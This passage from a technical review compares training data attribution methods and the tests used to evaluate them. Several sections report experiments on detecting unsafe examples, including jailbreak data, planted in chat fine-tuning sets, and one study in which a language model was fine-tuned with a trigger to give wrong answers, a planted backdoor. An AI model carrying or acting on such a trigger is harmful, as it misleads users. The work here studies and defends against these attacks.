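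Gradient similarity may do well because it is high for images that share a label and have similar representations in the network, and such images often do help a trained classifier. The score multiplies the similarity of two images' representations by the dot product of their error signals. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the dot product is about $0.9^2+9\times0.1^2=0.90$ for two images with the same label and $2\times(-0.9\times0.1)+8\times0.1^2=-0.10$ for two with different labels.

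This explanation is incomplete. If every class has the same probability, the error term in Grad-Dot's self-influence is the same for right and wrong labels. TRAK's correction can still pick out unusual pairings of image and label, but TracIn has no such correction. TracIn detected mislabelled images better than chance in a test on 1,000 images, 100 of them mislabelled, but that result may be partly luck.

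Beating chance on any of these tests is thus weak evidence that a method has captured what one particular model learned. A further reason, according to the study, is that LDS tests scores against newly trained models, so it measures how data affect models of a given design rather than how they affected one finished model. Scores from a different network can therefore do well if its design is similar. For a ResNet-9, scores from an identical network had an LDS of 0.32, compared with 0.21 for scores from a residual network with 1.5% of the parameters and 0.10 for scores from a larger ResNet-18.

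### Unsafe examples in chat data

Jiao and colleagues tested a different kind of cleaning in DATE-LM. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat examples, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and tested how well each method could find the unsafe ones. One unsafe example explains how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened. They ran the test separately with unsafe examples from three datasets: ToxicChat (97 examples), XSTest-response (66) and JailbreakBench (70). The queries were 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same dataset, and each training example's score was averaged over these queries.

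The score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is roughly the share of examples that are unsafe from the top of the list down to each unsafe example, averaged over all the unsafe examples. A random ranking scores less than 0.01. In a harder version, the researchers added 66 to 121 safe examples in which the model refuses a similar request. The table gives averages over the three datasets, with the harder version after the slash.

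| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
| DataInf | 0.563 / 0.328 | 0.552 / 0.304 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | – |

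Wildguard, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content, scored 0.827 and 0.817. It doesn't use the model under study, so its scores are the same in all three columns.

The methods in the top three rows use cosines, and their averages are higher in every case than those of the dot-product methods below them. Only the comparison between Grad-Cos and Grad-Dot isolates the effect of normalisation, because the other methods differ in other ways too. Normalising the gradients raised the average by 0.06 to 0.20 in the easier version and by 0.14 to 0.21 in the harder one.

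Without normalisation, ordinary examples with large gradients can outrank unsafe ones, and because unsafe examples are so rare, a small fraction of the ordinary ones can lower the AUPRC sharply. If 100 of the 10,000 ordinary examples rank above all 97 unsafe ones and the other 9,900 rank below them, the AUPRC is only 0.30, although the AUC is 0.99. The curvature corrections in DataInf and EK-FAC change how much each gradient direction counts, but doubling an example's gradient still doubles its score.

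So gradient length, which reveals mislabelled examples when they are ranked by self-influence, mostly hurts performance here. Exceptions include ToxicChat with the 8-billion-parameter model, where Grad-Dot scored 0.470 and Grad-Cos 0.280.

The safe refusals lowered every attribution method's average but hardly affected Wildguard. On JailbreakBench with the two smaller models, Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC scored at least 0.999 without refusals and 0.37 to 0.40 with them. A method that ranked the 70 unsafe examples and the 100 refusals above everything else, but in random order, would score about 70/170, or 0.41. These methods evidently detected the kind of request but did not distinguish answers that complied from answers that refused. Not every individual score fell, since LESS rose from 0.615 to 0.744 on XSTest-response with the largest model.

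The choice of query affects scores even more. Jiao and colleagues used prompts paired with the datasets' own labels. When they used Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses instead, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, which is no better than guessing. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients. The high scores in the table show that the methods can find training examples similar to known unsafe ones, which is easier than tracing an unsafe answer the model produced.

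Gradients can sometimes separate harmful examples from similar-looking harmless ones if the measured behaviour suits the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts, and included harmless examples with the same trigger in other contexts. Representation similarity wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless trigger examples, twice the rate of random selection. TracIn, which uses gradients, flagged 3% when it measured the loss on the whole response and 0.1% when it measured the logit of the answer. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by the logit version cut the rate of triggered wrong answers from 81% to about 5%.

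### Better detection, but a less safe model

Finding unsafe examples is useful mainly if removing them makes the model safer. Jiao and colleagues tested this on the version without refusals by removing each method's 30 highest-scored examples and fine-tuning again. GPT-4o then rated the model's answers to unsafe prompts from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating.

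| Model and dataset | AUPRC: Wildguard | AUPRC: LESS | Nothing removed | Wildguard's top 30 removed | LESS's top 30 removed | No unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, ToxicChat | 0.560 | 0.388 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Pythia-1B, XSTest-response | 0.930 | 0.724 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench | 0.989 | 1.000 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ToxicChat | 0.560 | 0.294 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
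| Llama-3.2-1B, XSTest-response | 0.930 | 0.792 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, JailbreakBench | 0.989 | 1.000 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToxicChat | 0.560 | 0.499 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest-response | 0.930 | 0.615 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 0.989 | 0.767 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

Wildguard detected unsafe examples better in seven of the nine rows, but removing the examples LESS chose left fewer of the worst answers in all nine. By average rating, LESS did better in only seven rows. It tied on JailbreakBench with Pythia-1B and was behind by 0.01 on ToxicChat with the largest model. On that model, representation similarity also detected unsafe examples better than LESS, finding them almost perfectly, but after retraining, 74% of the JailbreakBench answers had the worst rating, compared with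 55% for LESS.

A classifier like Wildguard detects whether a text is unsafe but doesn't measure how much the model learned from it. Some unsafe examples may have changed the model much more than others, and LESS may have found more of those. LESS may also have removed ordinary examples that made the model too compliant. In four rows, the model trained without LESS's top 30 gave fewer of the worst answers than one trained on no unsafe data.

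Some of these results could also be due to chance. With Pythia-1B on JailbreakBench, removing the training examples that either method chose seemed to make the model less safe than removing nothing. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 30, 10 and 30 prompts for the three datasets, with five answers per prompt. If so, a single prompt could change the XSTest-response result by 10 points, and LESS's lead over Wildguard there was 12 to 22 points. Averaging over five answers also doesn't remove the randomness of training.

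Those prompt counts match the numbers of queries that LESS used to rank the training data. If the prompts were also the same, LESS had an advantage over Wildguard, because it could pick out the examples that mattered for the prompts in the safety test, while Wildguard assessed each example without using those prompts.

### Choosing a set to train on

In data selection, as in removal tests, the examples with the highest individual scores don't always make the best set. Suppose a model takes one step of size $\eta$ on a set of examples with gradients $g_i$. If $g_q$ and $H_q$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the queries, that loss changes by approximately

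$$-\eta\sum_i g_q^\top g_i+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\sum_j g_i^\top H_q\,g_j$$

The first sum adds up the Grad-Dot scores. The second has a term for every pair of examples, and where the loss curves upwards, pairs that push the model in the same direction reduce the benefit. Choosing the $k$ highest-scored examples ignores the second sum and can fill the set with near-duplicates.

In DATE-LM's pretraining test, Jiao and colleagues reduced this problem by adding noise. They normalised the scores $s_i$ and chose the $k$ documents with the largest values of

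$$s_i+T\,G_i$$

where $G_i$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution and $T$ is the temperature. This amounts to drawing documents one at a time, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{s_i/T}$. At $T=0$ it simply takes the top $k$, and at high temperatures it approaches random selection. With a badly chosen temperature, some attribution methods did worse than random selection. At the earlier of two points in training, they needed a higher temperature than at the later one.

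Each method used whichever of four temperatures worked best for it. It chose 100,000 documents from a million, using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, as the queries. A 1-billion-parameter model, already trained for 10,000 or 30,000 steps, then trained on the chosen documents for 200 more. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven other tests of skills such as answering science questions and common-sense reasoning.

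| Method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Grad-Cos | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

MATES uses a small model to predict how much one training step on a document would lower the loss on the queries. The quality classifier rates how educational a document is, without using the queries or the model. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the average by at most 0.1 points, so BM25, representation similarity and Grad-Cos are effectively tied. Grad-Cos took about ten hours on eight GPUs to choose the documents, while training on them took an hour and a half.

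Better influence estimates would probably not have changed this much. Jiao and colleagues also tried choosing documents by measuring how much one training step on each changed the LAMBADA loss, which is essentially a tail-patch test used for selection. At 30,000 steps this method reached 50.36, still below the quality classifier.

The mismatch between queries and tests is a more likely explanation. A document that helps a model finish LAMBADA's passages won't necessarily help it answer science questions. At 30,000 steps, training on the quality classifier's choices gave the best results on both sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark and on OpenBookQA, another science test, where educational text should help. It gave no advantage on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. Simple scores may also do well because selecting a tenth of the pool only requires finding broadly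 suitable text. Jiao and colleagues add that methods which use the model could gain more over a long run by adapting their choices as it learns, and 200 steps are too few to show that.

The fine-tuning test avoids the mismatch because the queries come from the same benchmark used to evaluate the fine-tuned model. Each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama-3.1-8B, this time by taking those with the highest scores. RDS+ is a version of representation similarity that averages the hidden states of all tokens, giving later ones more weight.

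| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Grad-Cos | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Neither gradient method beat the random average on any of the three benchmarks, although both needed nearly twice the compute of RDS+. The random runs differed by up to 1.5 points, so many of the gaps between methods mean little, but RDS+ beat all three random runs on MMLU and BBH. BM25 was the best method on GSM8K and the worst on BBH. Near-duplicates among the top-scoring examples could have hurt the gradient methods' results, but RDS+ also selected the top-scoring examples and did well. The experiment didn't vary redundancy, so we can't tell how much it mattered.

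## Why do second-order and retraining-based methods predict retrained models better?

Second-order and retraining-based methods usually predict retrained models better because they estimate the effect of retraining, while the dot product of two gradients only estimates the effect of one more training step. An off-the-shelf embedding doesn't estimate an effect at all, but it can match good second-order methods after further training on retraining results. How well a method predicts retrained models therefore depends more on what its scores estimate than on which family it belongs to.

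### What the inverse Hessian does

Suppose a model has two parameters and is at the minimum of its training loss, where the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), training example A has the gradient (5, 0), and training example B has the gradient (0, 1).

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Curvature-corrected | 5/100 = 0.05 | 1/1 = 1 |

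The dot product ranks A first, the cosine ties them, and the corrected score ranks B first by 20 to 1.

Retraining gives the same order as the corrected score. At the minimum, the gradients of all $n$ training examples sum to zero. Removing A leaves a gradient of size $5/n$ along the first parameter, which moves until the gradient is zero again. Because the curvature in that direction is 100, it moves only $0.05/n$. Removing B leaves a smaller gradient, of size $1/n$, but the curvature along the second parameter is 1, so that parameter moves by $1/n$. The query's loss is equally sensitive to both parameters, so it rises 20 times as much without B as without A. This calculation is exact for a quadratic loss, apart from the small change in curvature caused by removing an example. It is a good approximation for other losses if they are close to quadratic over the distance that the parameters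 move.

High curvature often means that many other examples already determine a parameter. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye et al., 2025) points this out for linear regression, where the Hessian is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs $x$ and so measures how well the data cover each direction. Suppose 1,000 examples have only one feature and ten others have only a second. The curvature is then 100 times as large for the first feature's coefficient as for the second's. Each coefficient is the average target value of the examples with that feature. If A is one of the 1,000 and has a target value 5 above their average, removing it lowers the coefficient by 5/999, or about 0.005. If B is one of the ten and has a target value 1 above their average, removing it lowers the coefficient by 1/9, or about 0.11.

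The dot product still correctly predicts the effect of a single training step. Starting from the minimum, a step on A lowers the query's loss five times as much as an equal step on B. If training on the full dataset then continued, the steep curvature would quickly pull the first parameter back and undo most of A's effect.

*Better Hessians Matter* found that, in a controlled classification setting, more accurate Hessian approximations consistently produced better influence scores. This was not guaranteed, because neural networks violate the assumptions behind influence functions. Most of the approximation error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also found that this correction improves influence estimates.

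### When training stops early

Bae and colleagues' derivation of SOURCE shows how the correction should change if training stops before the minimum. Suppose that the gradients and the curvature stay roughly constant for $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, an example's effect on the final parameters is then proportional to its gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

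If training is long or the direction is steep, this is close to $1/\sigma$, as in an influence function. If training is short or the direction is flat, it is close to $\eta K$ whatever the curvature, as in a dot product. With the numbers from the example above, the order of A and B depends on how long training lasts:

| Learning rate × steps ($\eta K$) | A's score divided by B's |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.8 |
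| 0.01 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

The multiplier behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. People who compute influence functions often add a constant like $\lambda$, called damping, to keep the inverse stable, and usually have to tune it by hand. The derivation gives a reason for damping and a value for $\lambda$.

SOURCE splits the training run into segments, usually three, and applies the multiplier within each. It then multiplies an earlier segment's effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ for every later segment, so later training erases an example's effect in steep directions but preserves much of it in flat ones.

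### How SOURCE compares with other methods

Bae and colleagues trained a small network on about 6,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs. They measured the LDS with half the data in each subset, using scores from one training run or ten.

| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
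| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra follows the whole training run but sets the curvature to zero. Its low score suggests that SOURCE's advantage doesn't come only from using information about earlier training. TRAK depends far more than the other methods on using several models, and with a single model it does worse than TracIn, which has no curvature correction.

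SOURCE also had the highest LDS in the single-run tests on other data, including BERT (a language model) fine-tuned to classify text and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. With ten runs, it ranked first in every test except CIFAR-10. It needs six checkpoints, so it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. A version that needs less computation, because it averages the parameters within each segment, scored 0.42 on FashionMNIST with one run.

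Some of SOURCE's lead may come from damping. Bae and colleagues used almost no damping for influence functions ($\lambda=10^{-8}$). Their formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.002 for the FashionMNIST network, based on its learning rate, momentum and number of steps over the whole run. Influence functions might have scored closer to SOURCE with that value.

They also varied the share of the data in each subset. SOURCE stayed ahead, and the order of the methods was mostly the same at every share, unlike in the four-document example. But when the subsets left out only one example, every method's LDS dropped sharply. This is surprising for influence functions, since their derivation starts from a tiny change to one example's weight.

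To find out why, Bae and colleagues tested influence functions on linear and logistic regression, where they could compute the minimum exactly. In these models, the LDS rose as the subsets left out less data and stayed high when only one example was missing. The drop in neural networks is therefore probably due to random differences between training runs, which can be larger than the effect of one example.

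Influence functions also lost their advantage over TracIn when training was short. In two tests, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training data and trained for only three epochs (passes through the data). In both, TracIn had a higher LDS than influence functions, and SOURCE had the highest. In linear models, SOURCE's lead over influence functions was largest after a few epochs and shrank with further training. This matches the table of A and B above, where the dot product gives the right order early in training and the inverse Hessian gives it later.

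SOURCE also did well when a model was trained on one dataset and then another, and the test removed examples from the first. One experiment used rotated handwritten digits, with four angles in the first stage and a fifth in the second. The researchers had to pool the two datasets to use TRAK and influence functions. In these tests and the ones with short training, SOURCE with one training run typically beat the other methods with ten.

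In the top-k removal test, removing SOURCE's highest-scored examples caused more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods. This also held on CIFAR-10, and the gap was largest on the rotated digits.

### Why datamodels fit the LDS so closely

Researchers fit datamodels directly to the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the training data, so datamodels don't depend on a theory about curvature. The LDS measures how well they predict the outputs of models trained on other random subsets. If the fraction of data in each subset, the measured output and the training procedure are the same, the evaluation repeats the experiment used to fit the datamodels, but with new subsets.

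With enough retrained models, least squares finds the additive scores that have the highest possible Pearson correlation with the models' outputs. The LDS uses Spearman correlation, so this holds only approximately for the LDS, but part of a datamodel's advantage still comes from how the test is defined.

Testing on new subsets can detect overfitting. A regression with more coefficients than retrained models can reproduce all of their outputs by fitting chance variation, and it will then predict new models badly. But testing on new subsets drawn in the same way can't show whether the coefficients also predict the effect of removing one example, or the highest-scored examples. In the four-document example, a datamodel fitted on random halves of the data correctly ranks the three statements first, even though removing any one of them changes nothing.

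In practice, datamodels often do badly because researchers can't afford enough models. Suppose that the effects of the $n$ training examples simply add up and that training involves no randomness. A researcher trains $M$ models on random halves of the data and estimates each example's effect by comparing the average output of the models trained with it and without it. If the effects are spread over many examples, the expected correlation with the outputs of new models is roughly

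$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{M+n}}$$

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, made this comparison for an image generator trained on 5,000 photographs:

| Retrained models | Value from the formula | Actual LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 128 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 512 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The actual scores are all a little over half the ideal ones, as one might expect if training is noisy and the effects aren't fully additive. Datamodels fitted on the same 512 models also reached only 0.17, while TRAK reached 0.24 from a single trained model. On FashionMNIST, Bae and colleagues' comparison of 512 retrained models scored 0.11, below TracIn. By the formula, reaching an LDS of 0.9 on Zheng and colleagues' data would take about 21,000 models. A method can therefore estimate the right quantity and still score poorly if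 its estimate is very noisy.

Retraining can also estimate influence functions without computing the Hessian. Pan and colleagues fine-tune many copies of a model, each with a slightly different random perturbation of the training objective, and score two examples by how closely their losses vary together across the copies. The copies spread out in flat directions and stay close in steep ones, so the covariance of the losses approximates the influence function.

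On CIFAR-10, this method's LDS was similar to that of EK-FAC and above that of TRAK. Pan and colleagues used the correlation of the losses instead of the covariance because it worked better. They also ran a removal test on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model fine-tuned on 20,000 mathematics examples. At every removal size from 500 to 3,000 examples, removing the examples selected by their method lowered accuracy more than removing those selected by LoGra, which corrects compressed gradients for curvature.

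### An embedding trained on retraining results

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, compared several kinds of attribution method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on random subsets of four datasets of instructions and answers. They also trained AirRep, a version of the general-purpose text embedding model GTE-Small, for attribution.

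| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.039 |
| GTE-Small | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| TracIn | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| LoGra | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

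Among the methods listed above AirRep in the table, LoGra has the highest average and is the only one with a curvature correction. However, it also scales every gradient to the same length, as does LESS, which scores nearly as high without a full curvature correction. Normalisation may therefore account for much of LoGra's lead over TracIn. Compression also affects LoGra's average, which fell to 0.138, below LESS, with 1,152 numbers per gradient instead of the 18,432 used in the table.

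GTE-Small scores near zero on three of the datasets but matches LoGra on SafeRLHF, which mixes safe and unsafe answers. The amount of unsafe text in a SafeRLHF subset probably strongly affects the model, and an embedding can detect such text without information about the model.

To train AirRep, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 10,000 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on a subset of 1,000 examples, and measured every copy's loss on held-out texts. They then adjusted the embedding to give higher scores, for each text, to the subsets that had lowered its loss more. This training used none of the evaluation data.

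AirRep leads partly because its embedding was trained on the retraining results, which raised its average from 0.077 to 0.198. It also gives more weight to the examples most relevant to the query when adding up scores, which raised the average to 0.262. The other methods add up scores with equal weight, so 0.198 is the fairer figure to compare with LoGra's 0.185. Adding a similar weighting to LoGra or the untrained embedding, without further training, helped only marginally.

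AirRep is an embedding that takes only text as input and doesn't use the hidden states or gradients of the model under study. Even so, when Sun and colleagues fitted it to retraining results, its average with a simple sum rose from less than half of LoGra's to slightly above it. The same embedding did about as well as the best gradient methods on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, although all its training results came from the 0.5-billion-parameter model. It seems to have learned how data affect this family of models in general, which is largely what the LDS measures.

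Training for this purpose did not improve the embedding on every task. Sun and colleagues also tested whether each method's highest-scored training example had the same label as the query. On FLAN, where the label is the type of task, accuracy rose from 51% for GTE-Small to 86% for AirRep. On SafeRLHF, where the label is safe or unsafe, it fell from 91% to 87%, still above LoGra's 83%. The researchers think accuracy fell because the conversations used to train AirRep contained no harmful content.

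### The exception in diffusion models

Zheng and colleagues' image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. During training, the developer adds noise $e$ to an image and the model produces a prediction $\hat e$ of that noise. The loss is the squared error $\lVert\hat e-e\rVert^2$. To attribute this loss with TRAK, the natural choice is to use its gradient:

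$$\nabla\lVert\hat e-e\rVert^2=2(\hat e-e)^\top\nabla\hat e$$

The researchers happened to find that another gradient works better. Their method, D-TRAK, keeps TRAK's curvature correction but uses the gradient of $\lVert\hat e\rVert^2$, the squared size of the prediction, which ignores the noise actually added:

$$\nabla\lVert\hat e\rVert^2=2\hat e^\top\nabla\hat e$$

No theory justifies using this gradient to predict the original loss. The table gives the LDS for held-out images on three sets of 5,000 training images: photographs of cars and horses, photographs of faces, and paintings.

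| Method | Cars and horses | Faces | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.086 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.160 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.178 |
| TRAK | 0.236 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| D-TRAK | 0.337 | 0.287 | 0.324 |

D-TRAK also did better than TRAK in a removal test. The researchers removed the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest for a generated image, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same random seed. For cars and horses, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 8.97 using D-TRAK's scores and 5.90 using TRAK's.

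Zheng and colleagues also tried other combinations of the prediction and the noise, replacing the factor $\hat e-e$ with $w\hat e-(1-w)e$ and varying $w$ from 0 to 1. LDS was lowest at $w=0.5$, which corresponds to TRAK, and rose as $w$ moved away from 0.5 in either direction. Even using only the random noise, at $w=0$, gave a higher LDS than using the model's error.

Zheng and colleagues tentatively suggest that the error term obscures the information in $\nabla\hat e$, which describes how the prediction depends on the parameters. A well-trained model's errors are small and may be mostly random. Similarly, in text models, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradients of the words the model has learned. Zheng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues had already found that, in classifiers, gradients of the log-odds predicted the loss of retrained models better than gradients of the loss itself.

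When the researchers measured the effect of retraining on $\lVert\hat e\rVert^2$ itself, the LDS of D-TRAK's scores was close to zero, so the scores aren't simply good estimates of that effect. The researchers suspect that sums over training examples can't predict $\lVert\hat e\rVert^2$ well.

The result weakens the case for choosing a gradient by theory alone, but it doesn't count against correcting for curvature. TRAK and D-TRAK both make that correction, and both did far better than Grad-Dot and TracIn. Some of D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK may come from less noisy scores. On the paintings, averaging over eight models raised TRAK to 0.339 and D-TRAK to 0.342, which almost closed the gap, although on cars and horses D-TRAK still led by 0.354 to 0.286.

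Zheng and colleagues also tried many damping values for both methods and kept the one with the highest LDS, and this choice had a large effect. Both scores are therefore partly fitted to the outputs of retrained models, even though computing them requires no retraining.

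## Do the counterfactual tests agree with one another?

Counterfactual tests can rank the same training examples in nearly unrelated orders, even when researchers compute every effect exactly. In neural networks, some of the disagreement comes from random variation between training runs or from poorly tuned settings.

### Exact effects on a simple model

Li and colleagues compared counterfactuals on a logistic regression trained on 20,000 FashionMNIST images. A penalty on large parameters gave the loss a single minimum, so they could find the new minimum exactly after any change to the data. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training images by their effect, then changed one part of the counterfactual and ranked the images again.

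The comparison of rankings used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the strongest wrong class | 0.75 | 93% |
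| Behaviour | Loss and logit of the correct class | 0.41 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | 79% |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 59% |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.96 | 91% |
| Training process | One step and settling at a new minimum | 0.04 | 38% |

The soft margin always rises when the loss falls, so the rankings based on them must match. The extra weights vary widely. If the training loss is an average over the images, a weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of one image, while 0.00001 is like adding a fifth of a copy.

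The training process made the largest difference. One gradient step and full re-optimisation agreed on the order of only 52% of pairs. Li and colleagues represented full re-optimisation by the inverse-Hessian formula with some damping. A method that perfectly predicted the effect of one step would therefore do little better than chance at ordering the effects of re-optimisation. The two rankings still shared 38% of their top images, compared with 5% by chance. A test of only the highest-scored examples would therefore show more agreement than a correlation does.

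Li and colleagues also compared each estimator with the exact effect it approximates. The gradient dot product ranked images much as an actual small step did, but the agreement fell as the step grew, except for the logit, which is a linear function of this model's parameters. Influence functions also became less accurate as the extra weight on an image increased. For small changes, then, both methods can accurately estimate their own targets and still disagree almost completely on this model, because the targets differ.

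The researchers repeated the comparisons on a small neural network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The effects of one step and of re-optimisation were again nearly unrelated (τ of 0.06), but this time so were the effects of removing an image and of giving it extra weight (τ of −0.05 at a weight of 0.001 and 0.06 at 0.1). To compute these effects, they continued optimising the trained network instead of retraining it. After they adjusted the signs so that a supporting image should score positive both ways, the removal and extra-weight effects had the same sign for only 5% of images at the smaller weight and 11% at the larger.

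Unrelated effects would agree in sign about half the time. A likely explanation is that the network had not reached a minimum, so further optimisation changed it in much the same way whether an image's weight was decreased or increased. In that case, the comparison mostly measured the effect of extra training.

The choice of behaviour also matters in practical tasks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers, of which 500 had a wrong answer and 500 had an explanation taken from another question. Gradient methods detected the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 when they measured the answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing. Gradient similarity detected the swapped explanations better with the explanation loss (0.60) than with the answer's margin over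 its strongest competitor (0.24).

### What influence functions approximate in a neural network

Influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining a neural network without one example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch by starting from leave-one-out retraining and changing it in five steps until it became the influence function that people compute in practice:

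1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones. A network's loss has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches.
2. Penalise movement away from the trained parameters. Damping has this effect.
3. Replace the training labels with the trained model's own predictions. The trained parameters are then already optimal, so further optimisation no longer improves the fit to the original labels.
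4. Replace the model's response to the removal with a linear approximation.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately.

The first three steps change the target, and the last two introduce errors in estimating it. The target after step three is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters and $z$ is the example to remove, its parameters are

$$\theta_{-z}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1n\,\ell(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

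$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third is the penalty from step two. The PBRF therefore describes a trained model that has partly unlearned one example while otherwise changing as little as possible.

The first three steps caused most of the mismatch across several kinds of task. The third had the largest effect for a small language model trained for only ten epochs. The table shows how well influence functions predicted changes in test loss on MNIST, with Pearson correlation first and Spearman second.

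| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the original start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Continued training from the finished model | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

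So the same scores fail the leave-one-out test but pass the PBRF test. The experiment removed only 20 examples per model, one at a time, so correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance. All the PBRF correlations are outside that range.

Bae and colleagues (2022) conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the leave-one-out effect, and propose grading them against the PBRF instead. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models. But the PBRF is close to influence functions by construction, so agreement with it shows that steps four and five add little error, not that the PBRF captures how an example affected the model in training. Bae and colleagues defend this standard on the grounds that people who want to find influential or mislabelled examples rarely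 need exact leave-one-out effects.

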